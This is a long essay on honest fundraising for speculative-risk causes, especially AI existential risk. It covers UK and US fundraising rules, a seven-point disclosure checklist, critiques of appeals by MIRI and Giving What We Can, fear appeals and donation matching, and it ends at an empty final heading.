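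In the UK, charities must follow the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025). They must not mislead donors by exaggerating or leaving out information, and they need "appropriate evidence" for any claim that people are likely to take literally, even an implied one. They must also take reasonable steps to let donors make an informed decision, and they must not ask donors to cancel an existing gift in favour of a different charity. An AI charity can therefore argue that it does more good than a charity that provides bed nets, but it can't urge people to cancel their monthly donations to that charity.

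The UK code isn't legally binding, but the regulator investigates complaints and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken the rules. Withers' *Fundraising Regulator Issues Report Highlighting Need To Give Donors Clear Information* (2026) describes six breaches by Sportivater, a company that organises sponsored sports events in schools. Among other things, it hadn't properly disclosed that it could keep all the money if an event raised too little. An investigator can settle a question like that by reading contracts and accounts.

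In the United States, the right to free speech limits what states can make fundraisers disclose. Quimbee's *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, a summary for law students, explains that North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of the money they had collected in the previous year went to charity. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 1988. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988)*, a government must meet a high standard before it regulates what professional fundraisers say. The Court noted that the state could publish the figures itself and prosecute fraud.

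In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that states can sue fundraisers who knowingly deceive donors about where their money goes. Telemarketers had kept 85 cents of every dollar they raised for a veterans' charity, and Illinois accused them of telling donors that a significant share would go to the veterans. The Court allowed the case to proceed, but it also held that fundraisers don't commit fraud just by failing to volunteer what they charge.

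### Claims that nobody can check yet

"Your donation makes human extinction less likely" is a forecast, and these rules give little guidance on forecasts. A strict reading of the requirement that AFP's members use only facts they can document might rule out appeals about speculative risks, since nobody can document a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If documenting that a charity's staff believe a forecast is enough, members might be free to make almost any forecast.

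The British requirement for appropriate evidence is just as hard to apply. For a bed net charity, the evidence might be a trial. An AI charity could offer a survey of researchers, a book or a spreadsheet, and the regulator would have to decide whether any of these was enough. Fraud law doesn't help, because someone who sincerely believes a wild estimate isn't lying.

The rules also don't specifically require charities to state their moral assumptions, such as whether they count future people. A charity could follow every specific rule and still leave donors unable to tell whether its main number came from a large survey of researchers or a casual conversation.

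### Reasons to say more

One reason to go further is respect for donors' judgement. Donors disagree about how much weight to give future generations and tiny probabilities, and each is entitled to spend their own money accordingly. If a charity gives them only its conclusion, it makes these choices for them. This would be wrong even if the conclusion were correct and donors never found out.

Another reason to disclose doubts is to protect donors' trust. Donors who discover that one charity has exaggerated will be more suspicious of the next, so the exaggeration also harms charities that received none of the money. But trust can't be the only reason for honesty, because a charity that hides its doubts successfully may keep its donors' trust for years.

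Ian MacQuillin, who founded the fundraising think tank Rogare, objects that theories based on trust or on donors' wishes leave out the people a charity exists to help. He and Adrian Sargeant, who studies philanthropy, developed a theory called rights-balancing, which holds that fundraisers have a duty to ask on behalf of beneficiaries and must balance that duty against donors' rights so that neither side suffers significant harm. A fundraiser who doesn't ask, to avoid bothering anyone, may fail the people who needed the money.

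This correction is useful, but it becomes dangerous if people balance the interests of donors and beneficiaries by comparing how many there are of each. A charity could then justify almost any deception of a few thousand donors by claiming trillions of future beneficiaries, much as Pascal's mugger justifies his demand by claiming enormous stakes.

But the beneficiaries also have an interest in honesty. If an appeal misleads donors into funding useless research, future people gain nothing, and someone may die because the money wasn't spent on bed nets. Rights-balancing therefore supports asking firmly and leaving out details that wouldn't matter to anyone, but it gives much less support to hiding a fact that would have changed the donor's decision. Whether a fact would have changed that decision seems a reasonable test of whether a charity has to disclose it.

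### Seven things to state

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute during its dispute with Karnofsky, later worked for Open Philanthropy and wrote its 2017 guidance on "reasoning transparency". He advised writers to begin with a summary, to show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and to say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. That support can be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, an expert's opinion or a vague impression, as long as the writer says which.

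He was writing about research reports, whose readers have usually set aside time for them. An appeal has to be shorter, and it needs to include some things a report may not, such as what the next donation would buy. The table applies the idea to an imaginary charity that wants $500,000 to test air filters in care homes. The charity hopes that governments will install the filters widely before somebody releases an engineered disease.

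| What to state | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| The probability and its source | "We put the chance that an engineered pandemic kills a billion people in the next 30 years at 1 in 1,000, the middle of five staff guesses that ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50." |
| The steps from donation to reduced risk | "The trial has a 1 in 2 chance of success, governments then have a 1 in 25 chance of installing the filters, and the filters would prevent 1% of the deaths; there is also an even chance that somebody else would fund the trial without you." |
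| Value premises | "If you count only people alive today, bed nets are a slightly better buy, and we prefer the trial because a pandemic could also end in extinction and we count the generations who would never be born." |
| The strongest objection | "Governments already know that clean air prevents disease and rarely pay for it, and our 1 in 25 may still be too optimistic." |
| What would change our minds | "If infections fall by less than 10% in the trial, we will publish the result and stop promoting the filters." |
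| What extra money buys | "With less than $300,000 we can't run the trial and will spend your gift on our other air-quality research, and above $500,000 we don't need more this year." |
| Who is paid | "Our director, who wrote this appeal, earns $110,000 from the charity, and her brother owns shares in a company that makes filters." |

A reader can check the charity's arithmetic. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion deaths is a million expected deaths. The four chances in the second row multiply to 1 in 10,000, so the trial saves 100 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each. A reader who thinks governments have only a 1 in 250 chance of installing the filters would get $50,000 per life instead. The staff guesses about the pandemic change the price even more, from $250 per life with the highest guess to $250,000 with the lowest.

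Charities will find the first two rows hardest to fill in. If they worry, as the former GiveWell analyst did, that made-up numbers look more rigorous than they are, they can use words instead, provided the words are clear. For example, "We think this will probably fail, but we'd be surprised if its chance of success were below 1 in 100" gives donors a rough idea of the odds, unlike "this work could be critical."

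The objection disclosed in an appeal should be one that critics would recognise as their own. Charities are tempted to choose one that is easy to answer. A simple way to avoid this is to ask a critic to write the objection.

People less often state what would change their minds, perhaps because others can check the statement later. Karnofsky did it in 2012 when he listed what would persuade him to support the Institute. If no result would affect a charity's plans, donors should know that too, though the charity doesn't have to promise to shut down after a disappointing study.

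From all seven statements, donors can work out the advocate's stance, including their confidence, values, interests and relation to the money. The sample sentences total fewer than 300 words, so length is a poor reason to leave them out of a web page or letter. In a street conversation, the fundraiser can give the most important statements and offer the rest in writing.

### Two real appeals

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. Its appeal asked for $6 million and disclosed the finances behind that target (MIRI, 2025). MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years of spending in reserve, or about $16 million, so it was about $6 million short.

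MIRI told donors that it had moved away from the technical research that was its main work until about 2022. It now tries to warn people about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and to work out how governments could agree to stop anyone from building it. Its main project in 2025 was a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. MIRI admitted that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and said in a footnote that the book had cost far more than it had earned.

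MIRI's appeal quotes the book's central claim, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and says this is not hyperbole. MIRI hopes to alert the public, persuade politicians and give them workable plans. But the appeal gives no probability that somebody will build superintelligence this way, that governments will agree to stop, or that MIRI's work will change the outcome. A donor therefore can't tell whether MIRI puts its chance of success at 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and many donors would fund the first but not the second.

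The appeal also doesn't explain why informed people disagree with its central claim. MIRI mentions that some journalists dismissed the book but doesn't give their reasons. A newcomer would want to know that most researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues seemed far less certain of disaster, though they weren't asked to assume that anyone had built superintelligence.

MIRI didn't need to say much about its moral assumptions. If everybody alive is likely to die, a donor can want to prevent that without caring about the distant future. The same omission would be serious in an appeal that relied on the value of trillions of future lives.

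It's harder to tell what an extra donation would have bought. MIRI said $6 million would leave it modest room to grow, and that it didn't know whether its communications team would add one or two people or many. With $10 million in reserve and a budget of $8 million, it could have operated for about 15 months without raising any money. It didn't say which plans it would drop if the appeal fell short.

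MIRI's 2025 fundraiser fell short of its target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individuals gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, the donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Somebody who gave $100 in December to help close the gap may reasonably suspect that it would have closed anyway. MIRI couldn't have promised that it wouldn't, because it was very uncertain how much support to expect. But it had expected to spend a lot of 2026 raising the missing money, so it could have told donors that their gifts would free its staff for other work.

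Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) is clearer on this point. Forethought, which researches how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, already had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It wanted $3.9 million for further work, including research on preventing AI-enabled coups, and thought that without this money it might have to hire fewer researchers than it should.

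MIRI's projected budget allocates about two thirds of its spending to people, though the appeal doesn't list individual salaries. MIRI also publishes its supporters' names, and its *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy first among recent donors, with $15.9 million.

Besides its concessions about evidence and future people, Giving What We Can says on its catastrophic risks page that reducing these risks is the least tractable of the causes it gives high priority, and that a reader might doubt that the future will be large or good. It also says that one of the funds it suggests is its own.

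A reader of Giving What We Can's shorter page, *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, learns much less. The page invites donations to the charity's own Risks and Resilience Fund and says the money "goes where experts believe it will do the most good". It omits the moral assumptions and mentions only briefly that impact is harder to measure here than in global health. The longer page presents this difficulty partly as a reason to consider giving elsewhere, while the shorter page presents it only as a reason to rely on the experts Giving What We Can has chosen.

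| What to state | MIRI's appeal | Giving What We Can, long page | Giving What We Can, short page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and source | A warning without a number | Missing | Missing |
| Steps to reduced risk | Named, without odds | General | General |
| Value premises | Hardly needed | Stated | Missing |
| Strongest objection | Missing | Several | A brief mention |
| What would change its mind | Missing | Missing | Missing |
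| What extra money buys | Detailed finances, vague effects | No amounts | No amounts |
| Who is paid | Total staff costs | Says that one fund is its own | Says that the fund is its own |

Neither charity promises that a given sum will save a given number of lives, so their appeals are more careful than some of the early claims about AI. Giving What We Can could fix most of the problems with its short page by adding one sentence, such as "Nobody can test whether this work prevents a catastrophe, and the case for it is strongest if you care about people who haven't been born."

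Giving What We Can's newsletter appeal, *April news* (2025), has a different weakness. It introduces AI risk with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could develop over two years, and says that "many experts believe we're at a pivotal moment". It doesn't say which experts, how many, or how likely they think a disaster is. AFP's guidelines give a similar example of misrepresentation, in which a charity claims that the overwhelming majority of neighbourhood associations support it after seeing people nod at meetings. "Many" is a weaker claim than "the overwhelming majority", and Giving What We Can could have cited surveys to support it. To its credit, Giving What We Can also admits that the danger can feel speculative, and reminds readers that malaria kills around 600,000 people a year.

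### Does an emergency excuse secrecy?

In 2010, Less Wrong users argued about whether donors should expect the Singularity Institute to be as transparent and accountable as other charities. One defender conceded that it looked like a bad charity from the outside, because it couldn't measure its progress and had spent years building an audience before starting its main work. But the defender argued that nobody could have judged the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, by counting destroyed cities while the scientists were still working. The defender had read the Institute's essays and dealt with its staff for years, and thought this inside knowledge outweighed appearances.

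Donors might still refuse to fund opaque charities so that all charities have a reason to be more open. The defender thought this rule was admirable, but that a threat to the whole world justified an exception.

A critic replied that the Institute hadn't shown that work on AI was a better way to prevent extinction than work on other dangers. The critic also said its staff had discouraged outside criticism, and wanted much stronger evidence before ignoring the effect on other charities. In 2014 the critic added a note saying the Institute (MIRI) had changed a great deal and the criticisms no longer applied.

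The comparison with the Manhattan Project shows that some work can't produce measurable results along the way, but not that people can't explain their reasons for doing it. The project was also secret and paid for by taxpayers, who had no choice, while a charity is asking people to decide whether to give.

An emergency can excuse a delay, which is why firefighters don't have to publish a cost-effectiveness estimate before they act. But the Institute had existed for ten years, and one of its staff could have written a short statement of its case in an afternoon. The excuse also assumes that the emergency is real and that the charity can help, which is what the donor is trying to find out. If donors relax their standards when the predicted disaster is worse, charities will have good reason to make their predictions more extreme.

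A better reason for secrecy is that some information is dangerous to publish. A biosecurity charity shouldn't publish instructions for making a dangerous virus to prove that it understands the threat, and the Institute had a similar worry about publishing research useful for building AI. Such a charity can tell donors what kind of information it is withholding and why. It can also show the details in confidence to an independent specialist and publish the specialist's overall opinion. Donors would still learn less than they would from full disclosure, but they wouldn't have to rely only on the charity's word.

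### Can openness mislead people?

In a 2018 paper on science communication, the philosopher Stephen John objected that openness can lead the public to false conclusions, because many people misunderstand how science works. People who expect scientists to be unanimous and simply report the facts may distrust a well-supported result when they see ordinary disagreements and judgement calls.

He discussed the emails between climate scientists that hackers released in 2009. In them, scientists had written frankly about how to present awkward data, and many outsiders took this as proof of fraud. Several inquiries found no fraud. These outsiders had more information than before, but some ended up with a less accurate view of the climate.

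A charity that discloses more than its competitors may lose donations for being honest. A donor who reads that a probability is "the middle of five staff guesses" may decide that the charity is making things up and give to another charity that doesn't mention its guesses. Estimates for ordinary aid also depend on judgement, and a donor who saw only the size of GiveWell's discount for deworming might be suspicious of it.

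This is a good reason to disclose carefully. The imaginary air-filter charity could add that every cost-effectiveness estimate involves some guesswork and that its own involves more than most. It could also ask a few people from outside the field to read the draft appeal and explain it back. If they conclude that the danger is certain or invented, the charity should rewrite the draft.

The objection is less persuasive as a reason to leave the guesses out. John was concerned with science, where the public can often rely on institutions that accept a claim only after it meets demanding standards. Someone who trusts those standards doesn't need to understand how the scientists reached a result. No such institution exists for claims about AI catastrophe, and Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. Without a scientific consensus to rely on, donors have to trust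 a charity's staff personally if it hides its reasoning.

John also thought that scientists speaking as scientists should assert only what meets their community's standards, even if they privately believe more. This is quite demanding when applied to appeals. A researcher who personally puts the risk at 50% would have to present that figure as a personal view rather than a scientific finding.

### Interests and disguised aims

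Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about its ties to OpenAI when it made its disputed 2017 grant. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, and would join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

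Critics of the grant could therefore take these ties into account from the start. AFP's standards require fundraisers to disclose even potential conflicts of interest, and doing so doesn't imply that anyone has behaved badly. But a disclosed tie can still affect a decision, so people also need to know whether the person with the tie took part in the decision and whether anyone without a tie reviewed it. The guidelines also call for enough facts to let the people affected make an informed choice.

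Pay creates a more common conflict of interest. AFP (2023) forbids paying fundraisers a percentage of what they raise, presumably because it would reward them for exaggerating. But in a small charity, an employee who will lose their job unless the next appeal succeeds has nearly the same incentive as someone on commission. Donors can see this only if the charity says how long its money will last. It is up to them to decide how much such an interest should count against a claim.

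Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, whose employees have become some of the most sought-after donors in the field. In 2026 an adviser who has worked with large donors warned that charities might mislead them. Some fundraisers describe a project in terms of whatever the donor cares about, when its real purpose is something else. Others ask to meet for advice and then ask for money, or become friendlier when they learn that somebody is rich. Donors who notice this become wary of everyone, including honest people.

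Under AFP's long-standing guidelines, members shouldn't present a professional relationship as a personal friendship, and they should tell potential donors that they are acting for their organisation. This matters more than usual where donors, grantmakers and charity staff live in the same cities and go to the same parties, because a donor may not know which of the other guests plan to ask for money.

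It is harder to say when adapting an appeal to a donor becomes dishonest. The air-filter charity can fairly tell a donor worried about flu that its filters should also reduce flu, if this is true. But the charity would mislead the donor by saying that flu was the reason for the project, because it would drop the flu work as soon as that work conflicted with preparing for an engineered pandemic.

Such a conflict can arise when a charity tells a climate donor that its project to spare chickens from suffering will cut emissions. Persuading people to eat chicken instead of beef would reduce emissions but make far more chickens suffer. A charity that cares mainly about chickens would oppose the switch, while the donor might welcome it. A simple safeguard is for the charity to send every donor the statement of purpose it uses to decide whether a project has succeeded.

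A charity that asks Anthropic's staff for money may be tempted to disguise an aim that threatens their employer. MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and it says so publicly. A group with the same goal could call its work "AI safety research" when it writes to an Anthropic engineer. That description might be defensible, but the engineer would probably want to know about the goal. The money can also influence the charity. If a group that comments on AI companies gets much of its income from people who own shares in one of them, it should tell its readers and other donors how much.

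Even honest charities can cause problems when they all approach the same donors. Each charity gains by contacting a donor directly, but when hundreds do it, they waste one another's money and exhaust a donor who may already work 70 hours a week. The adviser thought most Anthropic employees would rather find a fund manager they trust than judge charities one by one.

Another participant in the discussion objected that there are only a few such funds and that the people who run them tend to think alike, so a few dozen people would decide where most of the money goes. Funds save donors from many pitches, but a fund also makes an appeal when it asks for their money. It should tell them the odds it assumes, its values, its ties to the groups it supports, and whether it would ever fund people who think it is wrong.

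## May an appeal simplify, alarm or press donors?

An appeal can give donors every fact they need and still mislead them by stressing some facts over others, sounding too certain or rushing their decision. But a careful appeal raises no money if nobody finishes reading it, so advocates have a reason to be forceful.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called this conflict a "double ethical bind". He said science obliges researchers to tell the whole truth, including their doubts. But they also want to prevent disasters, and for that they need public support and therefore media coverage. So, he said, they "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of doubts. He thought no formula could solve the problem and each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." Crooked Timber's *Google and the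 quote doctors* (2005) traces the passage to the October 1989 issue of *Discover* magazine.

Critics often dropped the last sentence of Schneider's statement. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) describes how a Detroit News editorial cut the passage. In a 1996 article, *Resources and Population*, the economist Julian Simon also added an opening that Schneider had never said, that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider replied by printing the whole passage in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. Uppsalainitiativet (2014), a Swedish climate blog, quotes his earlier denial that he had ever believed the ends justify the means.

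The misquotation was unfair, but even in the full version, the hope of being both effective and honest is no guide for someone who can't be both. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reports Schneider's claim that the lines about scary scenarios were a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. But he had described the same dilemma quite seriously in a journal the year before, and his more useful answer there was that scientists who try to advance their own view of a better world must first openly admit their values (Schneider, 1988).

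It's better to look for the most effective honest appeal than to trade honesty off against effectiveness. If enough effectiveness could justify some dishonesty, high enough stakes would excuse any lie. A technique is honest if it would still work on a donor who understood exactly what the advocate was doing.

### Leaving out caveats

Every appeal leaves out most of what its author knows. A shorter text still informs donors if the missing details wouldn't change their decision, but an author who leaves out a doubt because it might discourage them from giving is manipulating them. The imaginary air-filter charity can leave out the make of its filters, but it can't leave out the fact that governments rarely pay for clean air.

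Advocates may not notice when they cross this line. John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) is a study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk, based on interviews with 53 people and observation inside one organisation. The advocates constantly reminded one another to be uncertain and were suspicious of anyone who sounded too sure, but they often played down the uncertainty with policymakers, and one told Bliss that "you need to speak a different dialect with them".

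Advocates may change their vocabulary to suit an audience, as long as they still express their doubts. Few politicians want to hear about "Bayesian updating", so an advocate can say "we may be wrong about this, and here is what would show it" instead. But if advocates leave the doubt out, outsiders, including most donors, get a more confident message than insiders do, even though outsiders are less able to recognise the uncertainty for themselves.

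### Sounding more certain than one is

Only the speaker knows how sure they are, so a donor can rarely tell when an appeal misstates that confidence. One check is to compare what people say in public and in private. *Public intellectuals need to say what they actually believe* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. Fundraisers can ask themselves whether they would make the same claim, in the same tone, to a sister who was thinking of giving $1,000.

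The check also applies when people hide how worried they are. Less Wrong users argued about this in August 2010, the month XiXiDu asked for the Singularity Institute's evidence. A mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose complained in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance were driving people away. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one appeared.

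The critic argued that even if such claims were true, listeners had no way to check them. They would dismiss the speaker, then the cause he was known for, and some would avoid the subject so that nobody associated them with it. In graduate school the critic had met many clever people who had heard of Yudkowsky, and most did not find his claims credible. The critic concluded that donating to the Institute probably increased existential risk. Carl Shulman thought the Institute had done some harm of this kind but more good. The critic answered that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

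One reader replied that people can't choose how confident they are, only how confident they appear, and that changing the appearance amounts to lying. Another, commenting under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, recalled wincing whenever an interviewer asked Yudkowsky something he couldn't answer without sounding mad. Yudkowsky answered directly each time and came across as reasonable. This reader would have stopped listening if he had defended a more acceptable view he didn't hold.

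These replies are right that understating a sincere belief is dishonest. A researcher who thinks disaster is likely misleads a donor by saying only that it is "worth keeping an eye on". But the critic advised against volunteering extreme claims without strong evidence, and people can follow that advice without pretending to believe something else. A reader asked what Yudkowsky should do if a donor asked him outright whether the Institute's work was worth more than everybody else's. Yudkowsky could answer, "I think so, but I can't show you enough for you to rely on it," which would be honest about both his belief and the evidence.

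Another commenter thought that better public relations wouldn't fix the problem, because the Institute had too little justification for its claims. People who study epidemics have to satisfy peer reviewers and government funders, and they sound more credible partly because they have had to answer critics. This seems the best of the three explanations.

Extreme claims can also increase donations. A newcomer to the site pointed out that someone who thinks a charity is crazy gives it no less than someone who has never heard of it. A charity that repels nine people and thrills the tenth may raise more than one that mildly interests all ten. Repelling the nine hurts other groups that need them as officials, researchers or donors, but that harm doesn't show up in the charity's income.

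The critic's evidence came from conversations with acquaintances, which can't show how many people the Institute put off or attracted. In 2014 the critic added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute, and that its concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed. The critic had already admitted, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, written soon after the argument, that the posts had in a sense failed as communication.

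### MIRI's bluntness

The Institute, by then called MIRI, eventually made bluntness its policy. In the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May of that year, it said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring them:

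- Many other groups already take the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public.
- Audiences are tired of politics and know when somebody is manipulating them.
- Only the full message will persuade governments to do something as drastic as MIRI thinks necessary.

MIRI accepted that some people might discount it or stop inviting it, and said it was very likely making some mistakes.

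The first reason is the strongest. If advocates do soften their views in public, politicians and donors will think the field is less worried than it is, and somebody should correct that. The third reason is about effectiveness. MIRI says it speaks bluntly because it expects this to work, so in its case honesty and effectiveness favor the same approach. This leaves open what MIRI's staff should do if a softer message turned out to work better.

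*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a member of the communications team, gives rules that would help any fundraiser. The staff express their uncertainty, label conjectures, and don't knowingly use weak arguments. They also never demand more than they want in the hope of getting half. These rules make bluntness safer, and they are stricter than "say what you believe", because an honest person can believe something on poor evidence. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) welcomed the honesty but objected that Yudkowsky lacked a good record of predicting AI progress, and that he dismissed complaints about untestable claims by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them. Someone replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. That's true, but climate scientists can test their models against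 past climates, and there are no past superintelligences to test predictions against.

Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, offers some evidence that bluntness works. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements of their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

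Soares was open about how selective this evidence was. Few of the celebrities he cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some serious people will accept an alarming argument, but not that it would persuade more people than a milder one, because nobody sent a milder book to a similar group.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons when California's governor vetoed a bill that the friend had helped to write. The bill would have more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. The friend thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, since politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

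Soares wanted people who put the risk at 25% to stop dwelling on their differences with those who put it at 90%, and to say plainly that the situation is reckless and should stop. One commenter, speaking for the 25% view, had a more basic objection. They saw many ways a campaign to stop AI could make things worse, so they couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without saying how. Courage here means stating one's own view without embarrassment, including the considerable doubt that many people have.

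### Using fear

In May 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans as chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. He wrote in the telegram, which the New York Times reported on 25 May, that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that the world was drifting toward "unparalleled catastrophe". He asked for an immediate cheque. The committee needed $200,000 at once, over $3 million in today's money, for a national campaign to teach people that humanity could survive only with a new type of thinking.

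The telegram gave no probability, no budget and no account of how public education would prevent a war. But its readers knew that the bomb existed and had seen what it did to two cities, and the scientists on the committee understood the weapon better than almost anyone. The fear was therefore in proportion to facts that everybody accepted. The likelihood of a nuclear war and the campaign's ability to reduce it were speculative.

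A longer letter in January 1947 asked for $1 million and made a stronger claim, that in another war atomic bombs "will surely destroy our civilization". At the time the United States had a few dozen bombs at most, and no other country had any. The warning was much more reasonable for a war fought ten or twenty years later with thousands of bombs, and saying so would have weakened the appeal only a little.

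A frightening appeal is informative when the danger warrants fear and the charity states how likely it is. A donor who feels nothing on reading about a possible billion deaths hasn't understood the claim any better than one who panics. Some of the advocates in Bliss's study worried about their own "missing mood", a lack of feeling about the disaster they worked every day to prevent. Even so, appeals to fear were uncommon among the advocates studied. Such an appeal becomes manipulative when the charity offers a vivid picture in place of the probability, as B612 did when it compared explosions high in the atmosphere with Hiroshima.

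In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, covering about 27,000 people. The messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This means a random person who saw a frightening message has about a 58% chance of responding more strongly than a random person who didn't. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

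Most of these studies were about health, where someone frightened of lung cancer can protect themselves by quitting smoking. A donor frightened of AI can only send money to somebody who might help. Fear works best alongside an effective remedy, so a fundraiser who has frightened people is tempted to exaggerate the effect of a gift, which is usually the least certain figure in the appeal. It may be defensible to warn that "AI could kill your children", but not to add "give $50 to keep your children safe".

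Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Those who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The study did not measure donations, and reading a headline is a much weaker experience than months of campaigning.

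Appeals can also change people's minds about extinction without frightening them more. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Under a quarter thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one. About half thought so when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This prompt draws attention to something relevant that people tend to overlook, which is what an honest appeal should do. It would be manipulative only if the fundraiser hid that people reasonably disagree about how much those consequences matter.

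### Urgency, and "double your impact"

A deadline is informative if missing it would change what a donation can do, for example because a trial must begin before the flu season. A charity manipulates donors if it sets a deadline but would accept the same cheque a week later and do the same thing with it.

The Singularity Institute often used matching offers to set deadlines for donors. In the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Jaan Tallinn and the technology executive Edwin Evans promised to match every gift made by 20 January 2011, up to $125,000 in total. The next appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), had about 20 backers and ran until 31 August. In it, the institute told readers, "Now is your chance to double your impact".

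One reader objected that phrases like "donate now" created artificial urgency, but donated anyway. Another joked that only on Less Wrong would people call ordinary fundraising techniques "dark arts". A third asked what the backers would do with their money if they didn't donate it, and whether they had signed an agreement to spend it all on a giant party. The deadline was real only if the backers would have kept their money when it passed.

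The table shows how much extra money the charity gets because of a $100 gift, under different answers to that question.

| What would happen without the $100 gift | Extra money for the charity |
|---|---|
| The backers would keep the unmatched $100 | $200 |
| There is an even chance that they would give it anyway | $150 |
| They would certainly give it anyway | $100 |
| Other people's gifts would use up the whole matching fund | $100 |

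"Double your impact" is therefore true only in the first case. Even then, if the backers would have given the unmatched $100 to another charity, the match moves that money from one charity to another and adds nothing to the total, though the donor may think the move is an improvement.

One backer answered the question about the party. This person had $1,100 to spare and would give it in proportion to how much of its target the challenge reached, with an employer matching the gift again. If the challenge reached only 80%, the remaining $220 would pay for a party that wouldn't otherwise have happened. So for about 1% of the matching fund, the offer was better than the Institute claimed, though the backer called the plan "totally non-binding". Readers couldn't know whether the same was true of the rest of the fund.

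The Institute also had a better reason to ask for small gifts. To keep its tax status, an American public charity must get enough of its support from the general public, and gifts from a few large donors count only up to a limit. The Institute was running short of public support in 2011, so small gifts allowed it to accept more from its largest donors. A charity in that position can explain this to donors and doesn't need to set a deadline.

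Offering to match donations does raise money. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past supporters of a liberal American nonprofit. A third of the letters offered no match, and the rest offered to add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. Offering a match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and raised donations from 81 to 97 cents per letter, not counting the matching money. But a $3 match worked no better than a $1 match, so donors seem to have responded to the existence of an offer rather than to how much it added to their gifts. A charity could therefore raise more by advertising a match even if the matching donor would have given the same money anyway.

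An honest alternative may work as well or better. In *Matched fundraising*, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) report an experiment in which the Bavarian State Opera wrote to about 25,000 people to raise money for a youth project. Some letters announced that a donor had already given €60,000, while others used the same money to match gifts one for one. Those who gave sent an average of €74 when the letter didn't mention the large donor, €92 when it offered the match and €132 when it only announced the gift. About as many people gave in each group. Opera audiences in Munich may not resemble people worried about AI, but a charity whose backer will give regardless has little excuse for not trying a plain announcement first.

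Pressure can also lead people to give more than they can afford. A donor called Rain gave the whole balance of a bank account in each challenge, $2,700 in the first and $5,100 in the second. Rain turned out to have a secure job, investments and a family who could help, and other readers then argued over whether somebody without these could sensibly do the same. A student who gave $100 wrote, "I can't not afford it." Donors announced their gifts in public and received approval points from other users, which led one of them to joke that the Institute was selling the points.

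Nobody seems to have forced or deceived these donors. But a charity that believes each dollar saves several lives will struggle to see any gift as too large, so it needs a rule that doesn't depend on that estimate. It could tell donors to keep several months of living costs in reserve, and offer to return any gift a donor regrets within a month.

### Does candour cost donations?

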